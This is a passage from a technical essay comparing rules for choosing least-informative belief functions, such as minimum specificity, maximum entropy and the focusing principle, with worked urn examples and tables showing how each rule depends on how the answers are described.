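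For the urn, we can therefore either keep the beliefs of 0.5 and add 1/6 to each colour, or add nothing and reduce the beliefs in the pairs to 1/3. The second option fits the aim of minimum specificity better, since it commits us to nothing that the evidence doesn't support. But it violates the constraints that the principle requires us to respect.

If the approximation must be a possibility measure, the choice is finite. Montes and colleagues show that with n answers there are at most n! nearest possibility measures, and give a procedure that finds them. For the urn, it gives (0.5, 1, 1), (1, 0.5, 1) and (1, 1, 0.5). Each keeps the belief of 0.5 in one pair and reduces the belief in the other two pairs to 0.

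The problem also arises with real data. In *Learning Belief Functions from Data via Polyhedral Methods*, Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and Daniel use confidence intervals to estimate a lower and an upper bound for every set of outcomes. The bounds generally form only a "pseudo-belief function", which may not correspond to any valid mass assignment, so it has to be corrected.

### Dividing one answer into two

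Suppose we now notice that u3 comes in two shades, v1 and v2. The frame becomes {u1, u2, v1, v2}, and the expert's beliefs of 0.5 are in {u1,u2}, {u1,v1,v2} and {u2,v1,v2}. The expert has learned nothing about the number of balls of each colour, but the tie disappears:

| Solution | Index with three colours | Index with two shades of u3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on u1, 0.5 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.5/1 + 0.5/3 ≈ 0.67 |
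| 0.5 on u2, 0.5 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.5/1 + 0.5/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 0.5 on u3, 0.5 on the rest | 0.75 | 0.5/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.5 |

Moral and de Campos, who give this example, point out that the third solution is now the only one with minimum specificity. It gives u3 a belief of 0.5 and the other two colours none. If a colour has k shades out of n in total, the corresponding solution scores 0.5/k + 0.5/(n − k), and with three colours this is always lowest for the colour with the most shades. Minimising the index therefore selects whichever colour we happen to describe in most detail. Using nonspecificity gives the same result, while expected cardinality does not break the tie.

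Hsia's ordering is stable, because it compares the beliefs in corresponding sets and never counts their members. But it selects nothing in either frame.

### Maximum entropy as a rival

Jaynes's rule of maximum entropy gives a single answer for the urn, a probability of 1/3 for each colour. The average of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so two distributions can't both have the highest entropy if the family also contains the distributions between them.

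Maximum entropy also has an axiomatic defence, which Jaeger summarises. Shore and Johnson (1980) and Paris and Vencovská (1990) showed that, under mild extra assumptions, it is the only selection rule that satisfies a list of rationality principles. These include obstinacy and the principle that information about an unrelated question should not affect the conclusion. The defence assumes that the constraints contain everything the expert knows.

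But maximum entropy also depends on how we divide the answers. If we split u3 into two shades, it gives each of the four answers a probability of 1/4, so the probability of u3 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The minimum specificity solution for the four answers gives the same distribution when converted into betting probabilities.

The problem is worse for maximum entropy because it arises even without evidence. Halpern and Koller give an example in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* in which we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only proposition, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If we define "colourful" as "red, blue or green" and treat these as three separate propositions, the object is colourful in seven of the eight combinations of true and false, so the probability becomes 7/8. Minimum specificity assigns all the mass to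 the frame in both cases, so belief in "colourful" is 0. It runs into trouble only when the evidence leaves a choice between different belief functions.

Maximum entropy also yields a single probability when the evidence gives only a range. In Jaeger's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and maximum entropy yields 0.6, the value closest to that of a fair coin. A belief function can express the range directly, with 0.6 on heads, 0.1 on tails and 0.3 on the frame, so minimum specificity isn't needed to choose a value.

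### Can any rule ignore the description?

Halpern and Koller prove that a rule whose conclusions don't depend on how a problem is described can conclude little beyond what follows logically from the evidence. They call a rule robust if its conclusions never change when we add a second vocabulary, along with statements that link it to the first without adding information about the original question. A robust rule can conclude that a probability lies strictly between two values only if the evidence already implies that it lies between them or equals one of them.

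The theorem is about families of probability distributions, so it doesn't apply directly to every use of belief functions. But the same trade-off appears in the urn example. Hsia's ordering doesn't depend on the shades but gives no single solution, while Yager's index and nonspecificity give one that depends on them.

Defenders of maximum entropy have replied that the way a problem is described is itself evidence. Paris and Vencovská argued in 1997, according to Jaeger, that the choice between one proposition and several is relevant information that may properly affect our inferences. Halpern and Koller also conclude that some dependence on language is unavoidable, and suggest requiring inferences to be stable only under reasonable changes of description. For example, replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" should not change the inferences, but replacing "red" with "sparrow" may.

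This reply works when the description reflects what someone knows about the question. It is much weaker for the urn, where adding a second shade of u3 gives no information about how many balls have that colour.

As a repair, Jaeger proposes that before applying a selection rule, we merge answers until we reach the coarsest division of the frame on which we can still state the evidence. In his example, the evidence limits the probability of life on Mars to at most 0.9. Maximum entropy gives life a probability of 0.5 if we use one proposition for life, but 0.75 if we use separate propositions for plant life and animal life. After merging, the probability is 0.5 in both cases.

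We can apply the same repair to belief functions. For the urn, it merges the two shades of u3, which restores the tie but doesn't resolve it. It works better for the beliefs of 0.6 in {a,b,c} and 0.7 in {a,b,d}, where Yager's index gave different results depending on how many answers the expert hadn't mentioned. After merging, the four answers are {a,b}, c, d and everything else, and the index puts 0.3 on {a,b} however many answers the original frame has.

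The repair often gives only a range, not a single value, because it doesn't specify how to divide probability among merged answers. Its result can also change abruptly when the evidence changes slightly. If the evidence limits the probability of one of two answers to at most 0.999, the repaired maximum entropy rule gives that answer 0.5. If we raise the limit to 1, the constraint disappears, the two answers merge, and the rule allows any probability from 0 to 1.

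### When the indices disagree

Suppose an expert has a belief of 0.5 in {1,2,3} and 0.5 in {2,3,4}, and the frame has five answers. The mass on {2,3} can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The two extremes are:

| | 0.5 on each stated set | 0.5 on {2,3}, 0.5 on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Yager's specificity | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| Nonspecificity | 1.585 | 1.661 |
| Expected cardinality | 3 | 3.5 |
| Belief in {2,3} | 0 | 0.5 |
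| Plausibility of 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Yager's index is lower for the first solution, so minimizing it selects that one. The other two indices are higher for the second solution, so by those measures the second is less specific. The choice of index matters because the first solution makes answer 5 impossible, although the expert never mentioned that answer.

The indices disagree because they average the sizes of sets differently. The second solution replaces two sets of three answers with a set of two and a set of five, so each index compares its own average of 2 and 5 with 3. Expected cardinality uses the ordinary average, 3.5. Nonspecificity uses logarithms, which gives the geometric mean, √10 ≈ 3.16. Yager's index uses reciprocals, which gives the harmonic mean, about 2.86. The harmonic mean is never above the geometric mean, and the geometric mean is never above the ordinary average. Therefore,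 whenever Yager's index favours putting mass on the overlap, the other two do as well.

Miranda and colleagues write Yager's index as a weighted sum of beliefs, which shows why the two solutions score differently. With n answers, the belief in a set of j answers has weight 1/(j × C(n, j)), where C(n, j) is the number of sets of that size. When n = 5, the weight is 1/20 for sets of two or four answers and 1/30 for sets of three. Moving from the first solution to the second raises the belief in {2,3} by 0.5 and lowers the belief in {1,2,3,4} by 0.5, and these changes cancel in the index. The only other change is that the belief in {2,3,5} rises by 0.5, because this set contains {2,3}. This adds 0.5/30 ≈ 0.017, the whole difference between the two scores.

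It is hard to see why a belief in {2,3,5} should determine whether answer 5 is possible. Treating the indices as fundamentally alike, as Moral and de Campos do, doesn't help someone choose between these two solutions. Jaeger's repair doesn't remove the disagreement. After 2 and 3 are merged, Yager's index still selects the first solution and expected cardinality still selects the second, while the two now have equal nonspecificity.

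The lowest probabilities that fit the expert's statements are 0 for {2,3} and 0.5 for {1,2,3,4}. The first solution matches only the first of these bounds, and the second solution matches only the second. As with the urn, matching both would require a negative mass, here −0.5 on {1,2,3,4}.

### What the expert chose to say

Minimum specificity uses the numbers an expert gives, but not the expert's choice of sets. The focusing principle uses both, so it kept the beliefs of 0.2 on {u1,u2}, {u1,u3} and {u1,u4}, whereas minimum specificity moved the belief to u1 alone.

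Moral and de Campos's best argument for the focusing principle is that it recovers the speaker's original belief function. Suppose that function has masses of 0.2 on each of the three pairs and 0.4 on the frame, and the speaker reports the beliefs in those sets. The focusing principle returns the original masses, while minimum specificity returns a different belief function. Moral and de Campos show that the focusing principle recovers any belief function if the speaker reports the beliefs in all its focal sets.

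Jaeger makes a similar argument about probabilities. In his example, we hear that one party has won at least 5% of the votes in an election and its only rival at least 55%. Maximum entropy gives the first party 45%, the permitted value closest to an even split. But a listener would probably guess that officials have counted 60% of the votes, and extrapolate to about 8% for the first party. Jaeger suggests a general principle of choosing the distributions most likely to have produced the information we received. He admits that the 8% estimate depends on knowledge of how elections work, which the constraints don't contain.

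The focusing principle has the same limit. An expert's silence about u1 is informative only if the expert was free to mention it, so Moral and de Campos keep minimum specificity for sets that the questioner chose. In a question-answering system like Hsia's, the user may have a belief in u1 that the system has not yet asked about.

The focusing principle doesn't always apply directly. In the urn example, the stated sets would need a total mass of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. If Moral and de Campos can't ask the expert for more beliefs, they add intersections of the stated sets, first of two sets and then of three, and stop as soon as a solution exists. For the urn, the first step adds the single colours and leads back to the same tie.

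### The cost of the calculation

The linear programme stays small when the expert makes few statements, because we need to consider only the stated sets and their intersections. Five statements leave at most 32 candidate sets, including the frame, even if the frame has 30 answers and therefore more than a billion subsets.

However, the number of intersections can double with each new statement. The worst case arises naturally when the expert gives a plausibility for each individual answer. Each of these statements amounts to a belief in the set of all the other answers, and the intersections of these sets include every non-empty set except the frame, which is a candidate anyway. With 20 answers, the programme still has more than a million unknowns.

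For this case, Moral and de Campos mention a 1991 algorithm by Lemmer and Kyburg that starts from a belief and a plausibility for each single answer. It finds a belief function that fits these values, but generally not the least informative one.

The focusing principle takes less computation when it applies directly, because it gives an explicit formula for the masses even if the stated sets aren't closed under intersection. Otherwise, each step of adding intersections requires another linear programme, which can start from where the previous one stopped. Moral and de Campos estimate that, in the worst case, this takes about as much work as applying minimum specificity to all the intersections at once.
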